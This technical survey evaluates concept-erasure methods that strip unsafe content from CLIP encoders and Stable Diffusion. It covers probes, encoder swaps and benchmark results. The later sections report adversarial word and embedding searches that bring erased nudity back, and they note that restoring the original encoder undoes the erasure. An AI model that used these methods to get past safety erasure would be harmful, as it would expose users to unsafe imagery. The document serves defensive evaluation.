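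NSFWCaps suits *SafeR-CLIP* because the benchmark selects pairs by caption similarity and the method selects its training targets the same way, though with a different encoder. The benchmark's gallery has only 1,000 items, which also makes it easier to search than ViSU's. The researchers will release the unsafe captions but not the unsafe images, so anyone repeating the test must generate new images.

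The improvement carries over to SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training loss. *Safe-CLIP* lowered SigLIP's average accuracy from 83.8% to 71.3% and raised R@1 for unsafe captions on NSFWCaps from 18.1% to 46.7%. With *SafeR-CLIP*, accuracy fell to 76.6% and R@1 rose to 72.1%.

The 11 accuracy datasets test recognition of things like flower species, car models and textures, so a perfectly selective erasure of unsafe content would barely have lowered accuracy on them. *SafeR-CLIP* still lowers it by 14.1 points on CLIP and 7.2 on SigLIP. A developer who uses the encoder only to screen search queries may accept that loss, but one who also needs it to recognise ordinary objects would probably do better to keep the original for that purpose.

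## Proofs and probes of what remains in the embeddings

All the tests so far compare captions with images, and an altered CLIP can pass them while each encoder still holds the concept. To check for removal, a researcher needs a test that works on one encoder's embeddings alone. The usual choice is a linear probe, which here learns to predict a label such as "unsafe". It computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

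where $x$ is the embedding and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The encoder itself stays frozen. If the probe then picks out unsafe examples that it has not seen before, the embeddings still contain the information.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on unaltered CLIP text embeddings of unsafe and ordinary terms. It detected 94.5% of new unsafe terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones. But it also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from neighbouring topics, such as combat sports and medical emergencies. A probe that still flags unsafe terms after erasure may therefore be detecting a topic that the model was supposed to keep, so the test needs harmless terms from these topics as a control.

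The result a probe should give depends on the method of erasure. The hamburger experiment may have made the target captions easier for a probe to detect by moving them to a separate region. If redirection were perfect, each unsafe caption would have the same vector as a safe one, and a probe would do no better than chance.

However, requiring a probe to do no better than guessing is too strict a standard for most methods. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten class. A linear probe recovered the class 98.2% of the time in the original model and 45.1% of the time in a model that had never trained on it, presumably because of features that model had learned from other classes.

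Yong and colleagues also compared how different models arrange the same images, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. On images of the forgotten class, a retrained model scored 0.80 on average against ten others, and the original model scored 0.58. The unlearning method SCRUB looked successful by accuracy, with 0% on the forgotten class and 99% on the rest, but it scored 0.52, so its model was less similar to the retrained models than the original was. Yong and colleagues treat a score outside the retrained models' range as a sign of incomplete forgetting, but they don't treat a score inside it as proof of success.

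### Linear guardedness

A probe can fail because of poor training or too few examples, so one failure is weak evidence that a concept has been erased. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a condition that covers every linear classifier at once. Embeddings linearly guard a label if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier predicts the label with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which ignores the embedding. Convex losses include the usual training loss for classifiers.

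They prove that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant output exactly when every class has the same average embedding. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average embedding. With a convex loss, the classifier's average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. So if all classes share one average embedding, always giving the output at that embedding does at least as well as the classifier.

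LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

$\mu$ is the average of all embeddings, and $W$ rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the label, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no label. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from a language model's embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than guessing, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

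A concept can still be easy to recover when images with and without it have the same average embedding. Suppose half of a collection shows beaches and half shows bedrooms, with nude and clothed people equally common in both. One coordinate of the embedding is +1 for nude people on beaches and clothed people in bedrooms, and -1 for the other two cases. Its average is 0 for both nude and clothed people, so no linear classifier can use it across the whole collection. But a linear classifier trained only on the beach images can use it to separate nude from clothed people perfectly, and a nonlinear classifier that also detects the setting can do the same for the whole collection.

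Something similar may have happened with the biographies. Erasure reduced the gender gap in how reliably the classifier recognised people's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings.

The restriction to convex losses also matters. For example, a linear score might be 1 for nine unsafe images, -9 for a tenth, and 0 for ten safe images. Both groups average 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 correctly. Logistic regression would not produce this rule, because its loss penalizes the one large error too heavily. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often an item from one group outranks an item from the other. In this example, the AUROC is 90%.

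LEACE also needs labelled examples, and its guarantee covers only the layer it is applied to. A guarantee for CLIP's image embeddings would therefore not extend to the text encoder or to the earlier layers of either encoder. Other layers need their own erasure, fitted in order because each change alters the next layer's input. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general protection against nonlinear classifiers is feasible without damaging the embeddings, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

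### Null-space projection for CLIP

Some methods delete directions from CLIP's embeddings without reference to class averages. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, use only the names of the classes, with no images and no training. Their method works as follows:

1. Encode the name of each class to forget and scale the embeddings to length one. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $T_f$. The names of the classes to keep form $T_r$ in the same way.
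2. The standard null-space projection would be $P=I-T_f(T_f^{\top}T_f)^{-1}T_f^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It deletes everything in an image embedding that lies along the forgotten names or any combination of them.
3. This may also delete features that the retained classes need. Mishra and colleagues therefore look for a gentler matrix $W$ (unrelated to the $W$ in LEACE) that minimises
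$$\lVert W-I\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert WT_f\rVert^2+\mu\lVert WT_r-T_r\rVert^2$$
The terms keep $W$ close to the identity, shrink the forgotten names and leave the retained names in place.
4. The minimum has an exact formula:
$$W=(I+\mu T_rT_r^{\top})(I+\lambda T_fT_f^{\top}+\mu T_rT_r^{\top})^{-1}$$
5. Multiply every image embedding by $W$, rescale it to length one, and classify it with the unaltered class texts.

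They tested the method on harmless classes, usually forgetting about 40% of the classes in a dataset.

| Dataset | Forgotten, before | Forgotten, after | Retained, before | Retained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 83.8% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Flowers | 71.8% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Cars | 82.2% | 0.4% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
| Dogs | 80.4% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 50.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 40.9% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 25.6% |
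| Mini-ImageNet | 60.5% | 8.3% | 58.7% | 52.2% |

Erasure reduced accuracy most on retained classes that resemble the forgotten ones, as with dogs and birds. When Mishra and colleagues erased three dog breeds, accuracy on unrelated classes fell only slightly, from 94.5% to 94.1% on Caltech101 and from 70.6% to 69.3% on flowers.

The 0% accuracy on forgotten breeds follows almost directly from the algebra. After an exact projection, a forgotten name has a cosine of 0 with every image, and almost any other breed will score higher. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that removing a class from CLIP's list of labels also guarantees 0% accuracy on it, without changing the image embeddings.

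The gentler matrix suppresses information but removes none, even where accuracy is 0%. For any finite $\lambda$, $W$ has an inverse, so each altered embedding corresponds to exactly one original. With a single forgotten name and $\mu=0$, the method shrinks the component along that name to $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its size, or about 1% at $\lambda=100$. That is small enough to change the label, but a probe can compensate by giving the component a correspondingly larger weight.

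Mishra and colleagues ran no probe. They report a "membership inference" score, which is only the drop in accuracy on the forgotten classes minus the drop on the retained ones. The term normally refers to an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data. They define a low score as better but later present their method's high score as a strength.

An exact projection would permanently remove the deleted component, but it would not make the embeddings linearly guarded. Linear guardedness requires the forgotten and retained images to have the same average embedding, and the difference between their averages need not lie along the direction of the class name. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* tests a projection that deletes this difference. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, this gives linear guardedness for the images used to compute the projection,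 although rescaling the projected embeddings to length one can make the averages unequal again.

In either case, the projection comes after the encoder. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges that its own version leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model's internal representations still encode the class. It therefore fine-tunes some of the final layers to produce the projected features directly.

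### What a paraphrase keeps

A small example shows what deleting one caption leaves behind. Let $u$ be the embedding of the target caption and $z$ a direction at right angles to it, both of length one. A paraphrase has the embedding $0.8u+0.6z$. An image of length one has a component of 0.3 along $u$ and 0.2 along $z$, with the rest in other directions. Its cosine with the target caption is 0.30, and with the paraphrase it is

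$$0.8\times0.3+0.6\times0.2=0.36$$

Deleting $u$ from the image leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.3^2}$, or 0.954. Its inner product with the target caption is zero. The paraphrase still shares the direction $z$, and its score depends on whether the deletion also applies to texts.

| Deletion applied to | Target caption | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Image only, as Mishra and colleagues do | 0 | 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.954 = 0.13 |
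| Image and text, both rescaled | 0 | 0.2 / 0.954 = 0.21 |

In the last row, the deletion reduces the paraphrase to $0.6z$, and rescaling restores it to full length. The deletion leaves nothing of the target caption to rescale, so the 0 given for that caption is an inner product. A score of 0.21 is well above the usual level for unrelated pairs.

The paraphrase's remaining score of 0.13 is high relative to other captions, because the deletion lowers their scores too. Two arbitrary captions have a cosine of about 0.5 in CLIP. An unrelated caption that has this cosine with $u$ and scored 0.15 with the image loses 0.5 × 0.3, which brings it to 0. The paraphrase then leads it by 0.13, which at CLIP's usual scale makes the paraphrase nearly 300,000 times as probable. A classification test would not detect this unless its list of labels included the paraphrase.

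The deletion hardly changed the image's embedding. It removed 9% of the squared length, and the result has a cosine of 0.954 with the original, so a probe could still use most of the original vector.

Park and colleagues doubt that deleting more captions can work for unsafe content. They collected 30 terms for each of seven categories, including violence, hate and self-harm, and computed an "effective rank", roughly the number of directions over which the embeddings spread. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. Those figures partly reflect the sample size, since 30 terms can span at most 30 directions and 210 terms at most 210. Still, the terms clearly don't cluster around a few shared directions. Directions fitted to six categories also covered the seventh much less well, and using more of them did not eliminate the difference.

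In the same study, deleting more directions also did more damage to harmless terms on neighbouring topics. These terms lost more of their similarity to their original embeddings, and more of their nearest neighbours, than ordinary terms did.

This doesn't contradict LEACE, which needs to remove only one direction to erase the single label "unsafe". A probe for a narrower label, such as "blood", may still succeed afterwards. Removing everything that unsafe terms have in common is a much larger task.

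*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits CLIP's weights. It splits weight matrices into separate directions and uses a language model to rate how strongly each relates to unsafe content. It then zeroes the contribution of the strongly related directions and reverses the sign of the moderately related ones. Reversal may make a search engine safer, but a linear probe can recover the same information by reversing the sign of a weight, so zeroing is better for removal.

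### Pairing old and new encoders

When a method alters both encoders, a low score for an unsafe image-caption pair doesn't show which encoder changed. The score can also stay high if both encoders changed in similar ways, which could be one reason why Safe-CLIP still matches many unsafe captions with their images. Pairing the altered text encoder with the original image encoder separates the two encoders' effects.

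The pairing makes sense only if the encoders still share an embedding space. *un²CLIP* (2025) swapped encoders between two versions of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 that take images of different sizes, and the hybrids kept comparable zero-shot accuracy. This gives some reason to expect a shared space among closely related models. There is stronger reason to expect one for Safe-CLIP, because Poppi and colleagues trained each altered encoder against the frozen original version of the other encoder.

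For redirection, the ideal result is easy to state. In the notation used earlier for Safe-CLIP, a perfectly redirected unsafe caption $t^\star$ has the original embedding of its safe version $t$, so its score with the unsafe image $v^\star$ is

$$\cos(\mathcal{T}(t^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(v^\star))=\cos(\mathcal{T}_0(t),\mathcal{V}_0(v^\star))$$

The right-hand side is the original CLIP's score for the safe caption with the unsafe image, and computing it requires no retraining. If the altered caption regularly scores higher than this, its embedding probably still contains some of the unsafe content.

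A low cross-paired score proves less than a high one, because the fixed rotation described in the first section would make every such score for the concept collapse without losing any information. The check also needs harmless pairs as a control, since harmless captions would score low too if fine-tuning had shifted the whole text space. For methods that change only the image side, such as DIET and null-space projection, the check is trivial because pairing their unchanged text encoder with the original image encoder restores the original CLIP.

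### How fast the concept returns

Brief retraining tests whether the altered weights still hold the concept in an easily recoverable form. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats rapid recovery as a sign of shallow suppression. In Yong and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, forgetting that looked successful when measured by accuracy was often easy to reverse.

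Language models can show the same weakness. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model whose accuracy on the forgotten material had fallen to zero regained almost all of it after retraining. Attempts to recover the material through prompts had failed, so the model would have passed a test limited to prompts. By contrast, *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a language model that can process images regained only about one percentage point when retrained on a fifth of the forgotten data.

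Recovery is hard to tell apart from new learning, because any capable model can learn a concept from examples. The proper comparison is again with a model that never had the concept. If the altered model learns it much faster, it has retained something from its original training.

The result also depends heavily on the method of retraining. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) made CLIP forget much of its general knowledge, then fine-tuned it on 120 dog breeds with several methods. With 16 examples per breed, accuracy ranged from 1.2% to 53.2%. Testing only the weakest method would have suggested that the knowledge was permanently gone. The benchmark has no control model that never knew the breeds, so even the 53.2% could be mostly new learning.

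### The missing tests of safety-tuned CLIP

A limited search found no published probe, cross-pairing check or retraining test of Safe-CLIP or its successors. *SafeR-CLIP* evaluates its model on retrieval, classification, image generation and captioning. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to a probe by measuring how much the spread of safety-tuned text encoders' embeddings has shrunk and how many nearest neighbours each prompt has kept. These measurements help explain why the encoders lost abilities, but they don't show whether unsafe content can still be read from the embeddings.

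The most recent successor, ShieldCLIP (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), was also evaluated on retrieval, generation and captioning. One of its ablations shows how misleading such scores can be. When the researchers trained the model with cosine losses alone, unsafe captions never retrieved an unsafe image, but unsafe images retrieved an unsafe caption 100% of the time. Both results come from the same pair of encoders, so the first cannot mean that the concept was gone.

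ShieldCLIP's full training also includes a term that matches each unsafe caption with its own unsafe image, to keep the two coherent while both move towards safe content. The match may depend on harmless details such as the setting, but only a probe could show whether it does.

Such a probe would need little compute, but on ViSU it could score well just by detecting generated images, because only the unsafe images are synthetic. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues avoid this problem in a new dataset, ViSUv2, by labelling each generated caption and image separately. About 39% of its generated images and 17% of its generated captions are labelled "safe", so a researcher could train the probe on generated items alone. The labels come from automatic classifiers, and in a check of 1,000 pairs people agreed with them on 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. Even a probe that judged every image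 as those people did would therefore be marked wrong on about one in five images.

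## Putting the altered encoder into a generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, which allows a more direct test of erasure. In an encoder swap, the researcher replaces the original encoder with the altered one and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged, then enters unsafe prompts and counts the unsafe pictures. The count can differ a lot from what one would expect from similarity scores, partly because the generator and the similarity calculation use different outputs of the encoder.

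### What Stable Diffusion reads from CLIP

Stable Diffusion v1.4 splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a marker at the start and another at the end, then repeats the end marker until the list has 77 tokens. The text encoder turns this list into 77 hidden states, $h_1$ to $h_{77}$, one for each position. Each hidden state is a vector of 768 numbers.

To compute a similarity score, CLIP keeps only the hidden state at the first closing marker, $h_e$. It then applies the learned projection, here written as a matrix $W$, and rescales the result:

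$$y=\frac{Wh_e}{\lVert Wh_e\rVert}$$

Stable Diffusion skips this step and uses all 77 hidden states as they are. They go to the network that makes the picture, a U-Net, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, describe how the text enters this network through cross-attention. Each location in the unfinished picture produces a query $q$. Each text position $j$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, both computed from $h_j$ with fixed matrices. The location then receives

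$$\sum_{j=1}^{77}a_jv_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{i}\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. A location where a horse is taking shape can therefore draw mainly on the position of the word "horse".

If a developer changes only the projection $W$, the cosine between an unsafe caption and its picture could fall to almost any value, but the generator would produce the same pictures as before because it never uses $W$. Conversely, a change to the other 76 hidden states could in principle alter the pictures without affecting any similarity score.

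Some erasure methods cannot affect a text-to-image generator. DIET and the null-space projection of Mishra and colleagues did well in classification tests, but they change only the image side of CLIP, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use.

Fine-tuning the text encoder usually affects the generator, but only indirectly. Safe-CLIP's losses depend on a caption only through $y$, and the last layer's output at positions other than the closing marker does not affect $y$. Training therefore does not constrain that output directly, but still changes it because each layer applies the same weights at every position. An adjustment that makes the output at the closing marker insensitive to a stabbing will probably do something similar at the word "stabs", but the training does not guarantee this.

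An unsafe word also leaves traces in later positions, because each position takes in information from those before it. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2024) notes that in "An image of Church", the vector for "Church" also carries weak information from the surrounding words. The study attributes small side effects on concepts its method should have left alone to this mixing. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) represents "Van Gogh" by the vector for "Gogh" alone, because that position has already taken in "Van". If the third token of a prompt is unsafe, 74 of the 77 positions can carry some trace of it, but a similarity score uses only one of them.

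### Safe-CLIP in Stable Diffusion

Poppi and colleagues put Safe-CLIP's text encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generated five images for each prompt. Two automatic detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, classified the images as safe or unsafe, so the figures include their mistakes. One set of prompts was ViSU's unsafe test captions, which come from the same language model as Safe-CLIP's training captions. The other was I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), 4,703 prompts that users had written for image generators. I2P is the usual test in this field, and every erasure method compared in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) uses it for NSFW content.

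They also combined the swap with two existing defences, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). A negative prompt is a text that the generator steers away from. SLD similarly steers it away from a fixed list of unsafe concepts, at a strength the operator chooses. The table gives the share of unsafe images.

| Stable Diffusion v1.4 with | I2P, original CLIP | I2P, Safe-CLIP | ViSU, original CLIP | ViSU, Safe-CLIP |
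|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 35.7% | 22.2% | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| Negative prompts | 24.4% | 18.9% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| SLD, weak | 25.6% | 19.8% | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| SLD, medium | 17.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| SLD, strong | 13.5% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

With no other defence, the swap removed 86% of the unsafe images for ViSU captions but only 38% for I2P prompts. The I2P figure better indicates how a public generator would behave, since users don't write like the language model that made ViSU. Strong SLD alone did better than Safe-CLIP alone on I2P, though not on ViSU.

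The two sets also differ in how openly unsafe their text is. GPT-3.5 classified 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe captions as NSFW but only 13.9% of the I2P prompts. Another classifier gave 80.9% and 52.8%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Many I2P prompts seem to contain little openly unsafe content for Safe-CLIP to remove, yet they still produce unsafe pictures. The unsafe part of those pictures probably comes from the U-Net, which learned from its own training images what tends to accompany certain harmless words.

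Safe-CLIP nevertheless reduced unsafe images on I2P, and by surprisingly similar amounts, between 35% and 43%, in all seven categories, from hate to illegal activity. Fine-tuning on COCO-style captions may have pulled prompts somewhat towards everyday scenes, whatever their content. Poppi and colleagues could have tested this with the model they fine-tuned on only the safe half of ViSU, but they report only its retrieval scores. They also don't report how often the detectors flag pictures made from safe captions, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining 3.6% on ViSU is false alarms.

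The baseline seems to warrant some caution. In their supplement, the unmodified generator produced unsafe images for 43.8% of ViSU's unsafe test captions according to the same two detectors, compared with 26.2% in the main results. They don't explain the difference, but they may have combined the detectors' decisions differently.

The swap did little damage to ordinary pictures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images depart from those of real ones. The swap raised FID from 14.7 to 15.7 on COCO captions and from 20.1 to 21.9 on LAION-400M captions. Strong SLD raised it further, to 19.2 and 28.9, which is one reason to prefer the swap even where SLD blocks more unsafe content.

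### When two defences interfere

Adding Safe-CLIP to strong SLD hardly changed the I2P rate, and raised it slightly in five of the seven categories. The rate for illegal activity, for example, rose from 11.2% to 13.1%. The interference was clearer in Stable Diffusion v2.0, which uses the OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 text encoder. Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned that encoder in the same way.

| Stable Diffusion v2.0, I2P prompts | Original encoder | Altered encoder |
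|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| Negative prompts | 28.3% | 13.7% |
| SLD, weak | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| SLD, medium | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| SLD, strong | 12.4% | 16.6% |

Strong SLD lowered the rate by 24.5 points with the original encoder but by 0.6 points with the altered one. The two defences together did worse than strong SLD alone. Poppi and colleagues suggest that guidance this strong doesn't combine well with their fine-tuned embedding space.

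The way guidance works offers a more specific explanation. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the picture once with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and once with an empty text, $\epsilon_u$. The generator then exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_u+s(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)$$

SLD makes another prediction from its list of unsafe concepts and steers the image away from it. The generator has to encode that list too, presumably with the altered encoder after the swap. If Safe-CLIP redirects "violence" and "nudity" to something harmless, SLD will steer away from that instead of from the unsafe concepts.

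This explanation can't be complete, because negative prompts pass through the same encoder and still lowered the rate from 17.2% to 13.7%. In v1.4, strong SLD also kept some of its effect with the altered encoder, lowering the rate from 22.2% to 13.0%. A developer could test the explanation by using the original encoder for the list of unsafe concepts and the altered one for the user's prompt.

### Captions for unsafe photographs

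The swap also works in LLaVA, a language model that generates text from pictures. Like Stable Diffusion, LLaVA uses many hidden states instead of the single projected vector, one from CLIP's image encoder for each patch of the picture. Poppi and colleagues replaced the encoder, gave LLaVA the real unsafe photographs from their retrieval tests, and asked it to describe them. GPT-3.5 then classified each description as NSFW or not.

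| Model | NudeNet | Web addresses | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 62.6% | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| with Safe-CLIP | 26.7% | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 66.4% | 46.4% | 24.6% |
| with Safe-CLIP | 10.0% | 6.8% | 11.7% |

The newer LLaVA, which takes larger images, benefited more on nudity. On SMID, the swap roughly halved the rate in both.

A harmless description can be false. In one published retrieval example, Safe-CLIP matched a photograph of a woman in lingerie with a caption about a girl enjoying music with headphones. If LLaVA described the photograph that way, it would get a perfect safety score but mislead a blind user or a content moderator. Poppi and colleagues found that general accuracy fell moderately. LLaVA 1.5 dropped from 87.0% to 82.8% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, and from 54.8% to 50.4% on questions about diagrams. These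 tests use ordinary images, so they don't show how accurately the model describes unsafe ones.

### Everyday objects

Yang and colleagues tested CLIPErase in Stable Diffusion with captions from Flickr30K that mention several objects. One caption describes a woman holding an apple beside a display of oranges, apples and melons. The generator should leave out the apple and draw the rest. They then used an object detector, YOLOv5, to check whether the erased object appeared in the pictures.

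| Erased object | Found, original CLIP | Found, CLIPErase |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 2% |
| Bicycle | 90% | 8% |
| Chair | 84% | 6% |
| Elephant | 88% | 6% |

This is the clearest evidence that changing CLIP can affect the generated pictures, since the detector is independent of CLIP and the objects are easy to recognise. However, the sample is small. Yang and colleagues used 50 captions per object and mention 400 images per model, which would be two per caption, but all eight rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 images per object. If there were only 50, the 2% for apples is a single picture, and the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

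The paper gives no detection rates for the objects that should have stayed. Those objects do appear in the published examples, but an encoder that made the generator produce only featureless images would also score near 0% in this table. Running the same detector on the oranges would have taken little extra work.

Training can lower CLIPErase's forgetting loss by changing either the text encoder or the image encoder. If it had changed mainly the image encoder, classification accuracy could have fallen to 0% with little effect on Stable Diffusion, which uses only the text encoder. The detection rates show that the text encoder changed enough to affect the generated images.

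### Clipout and the erasure of a face

Liu and Mu (2025), in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, alter the encoder without any images or retained examples. Their method, Clipout, needs only a prompt that describes the concept. It takes the prompt's embedding $z$ and makes $N$ copies, setting a random selection of coordinates to zero in each. If $m_i$ is the i-th mask, made of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, training minimises

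$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z\odot m_i,\,z\odot m_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z\odot m_i,\,z\odot m_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. A copy always has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the numerator is constant. The loss can fall only if different copies of the same embedding become less alike. Ordinary contrastive training often does the opposite and treats such copies as matching pairs.

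The copies can't point in opposite directions, though Liu and Mu write that they tend to end up that way. The dot product of two copies is the sum of $z_k^2$ over the coordinates that both masks keep, and a sum of squares is never negative. Training can, however, concentrate the embedding's length in a few coordinates, which lowers the average cosine between copies. If each coordinate survives with a probability of one half, two copies of an embedding spread evenly over hundreds of coordinates have an average cosine of about 0.5. If a single coordinate holds all the length, the average is 0.25, counting the cosine as 0 when a copy is empty. Clipout may well ruin the target's embedding, but not in the way Liu and Mu describe.

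Their argument that other concepts survive has the same weakness. It relies on the masked copies spreading evenly over a sphere, which is impossible for vectors that are never more than 90 degrees apart. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method spares other concepts.

In one experiment, Liu and Mu taught Stable Diffusion the face of a real person under the made-up name "sks" and then removed it. When they used DreamBooth, a common personalisation method, to teach the face, a face detector failed to find a face in 6% of the pictures of "sks person" before the erasure and 94% after it. For the prompt "a photo of female person", it failed on only 3%, so the erasure did little damage, at least for this neighbouring prompt.

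Clipout appears to have removed the whole face, not just the likeness. The score for similarity to the real person fell from 0.66 to 0.33. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), an older method that retrains the generator itself, reached 0.24 while the detector still found a face in two thirds of its pictures. Removing everything is acceptable for "sks", a string with no other use. But the word "nude" also occurs in requests for lipstick and for copies of Renaissance paintings, so an experiment with a made-up name gives little idea of how much erasing "nude" would harm the results for such requests.

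### What the swap leaves in the generator

Swapping the encoder changes only the U-Net's input. The U-Net keeps all its weights, including those used to generate nudity or wounds. In the DreamBooth experiment, for example, personalisation had changed the U-Net's weights, and Clipout left those changes in place.

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the text encoder is a separate component, and OpenAI has published the original. Anyone who has the whole generator can therefore undo the erasure by putting the original encoder back, which takes about as much effort as removing a filter. This weakens the advantage that Poppi and colleagues see in building protection into the weights instead of using a filter.

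The swap protects better when users can only send text to a company's server, because they can't replace the encoder or pass their own vectors to the U-Net. They can still write prompts that the altered encoder fails to redirect, and the I2P results suggest that many ordinary prompts are among them.

Other methods change the U-Net instead. ESD trains it so that its prediction for the target prompt $c$ becomes

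$$\epsilon^{*}(\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon^{*}(c)-\epsilon^{*}(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\epsilon^{*}$ is the original network's prediction, $\varnothing$ the empty text and $\eta$ the strength. This is guidance with its sign reversed and then trained into the weights. In the comparison by Poppi and colleagues, ESD trained to forget "nudity" lowered the rate of unsafe images for I2P's sexual prompts from 24.8% to 17.7%, and the encoder swap lowered it to 15.9%. Changing the U-Net therefore doesn't automatically suppress more than changing the encoder does. Its advantage is that no one can restore the old behaviour by exchanging the encoder.

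Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) apply Safe-CLIP's idea of redirection to the U-Net in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*. They generate unsafe images, edit each into a safe version of the same scene, and replace the empty text in ESD's formula with the safe caption and image. Their pairs should match more closely than ViSU's because the editing program only dresses the person and keeps the background. On I2P prompts, one detector flagged nudity in 51.0% of the original generator's images, 8.0% of ESD's and 2.7% of theirs.

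Low rates from ordinary prompts still leave open whether the U-Net has lost the concept or only fails to reach it from those words.

### Results that change with the test

Saha and colleagues used several kinds of attack to compare erasure methods in Stable Diffusion v1.4, including their own method, PARSE. In each attack, a program searches for inputs that bring the erased concept back. Some attacks search for words, while others search for an embedding, which gives the attacker far more options because it need not correspond to any word. The table gives the attacks' success rates for nudity. AdvUnlearn is especially relevant here because it retrains the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged.

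| Method | Ordinary prompts | Word search without access to the model | Word search with access | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 89.9% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| ESD | 4.2% | 36.5% | 44.2% | 86.1% |
| AdaVD | 2.1% | 70.4% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 67.7% |
| STEREO | 2.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| PARSE | 2.1% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% |

All five methods look nearly equal with ordinary prompts. AdvUnlearn also withstood both word searches, so a test limited to words would have ranked this altered encoder with the best methods. But the embedding search succeeded against it in two thirds of cases. The gap was even larger for "garbage truck", where ordinary prompts succeeded 0% of the time and the embedding search 91.3%.

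*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* introduces AdaVD, which deletes the part of each position's value vector that lies along the target's value vector. The concept almost disappeared when prompts named it, but other wordings still produced it, as in the earlier example of a caption and its paraphrase.

A successful embedding search doesn't prove that the generator still contained the concept. The search uses pictures of the target, and with enough freedom it might find an embedding that makes a generator that was never trained on garbage trucks produce one. As with retraining, a proper comparison needs a generator without the concept. The results for PARSE also deserve somewhat less weight, because the method repeatedly searches for such embeddings during erasure and blocks them, so it has already been trained against much the same kind of attack.

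Even attacks with the same name can give different results when different researchers run them. Kim and colleagues also tested how well ESD and another method, RECE, erase nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Method and attack | Saha and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, word search with access | 44.2% | 12.6% |
| ESD, word search without access | 36.5% | 67.4% |
| RECE, word search with access | 54.0% | 3.2% |
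| RECE, word search without access | 8.7% | 8.4% |

RECE appears to fail against an attacker with access to the model in one study and to be nearly immune in the other. The prompts, attack settings and detector could all contribute to this difference. Kim and colleagues' two detectors found nudity in 51.0% and 29.7% of the same pictures from the original generator. A single success rate for an altered encoder, such as the 22.2% for Safe-CLIP, therefore describes that encoder under one set-up.

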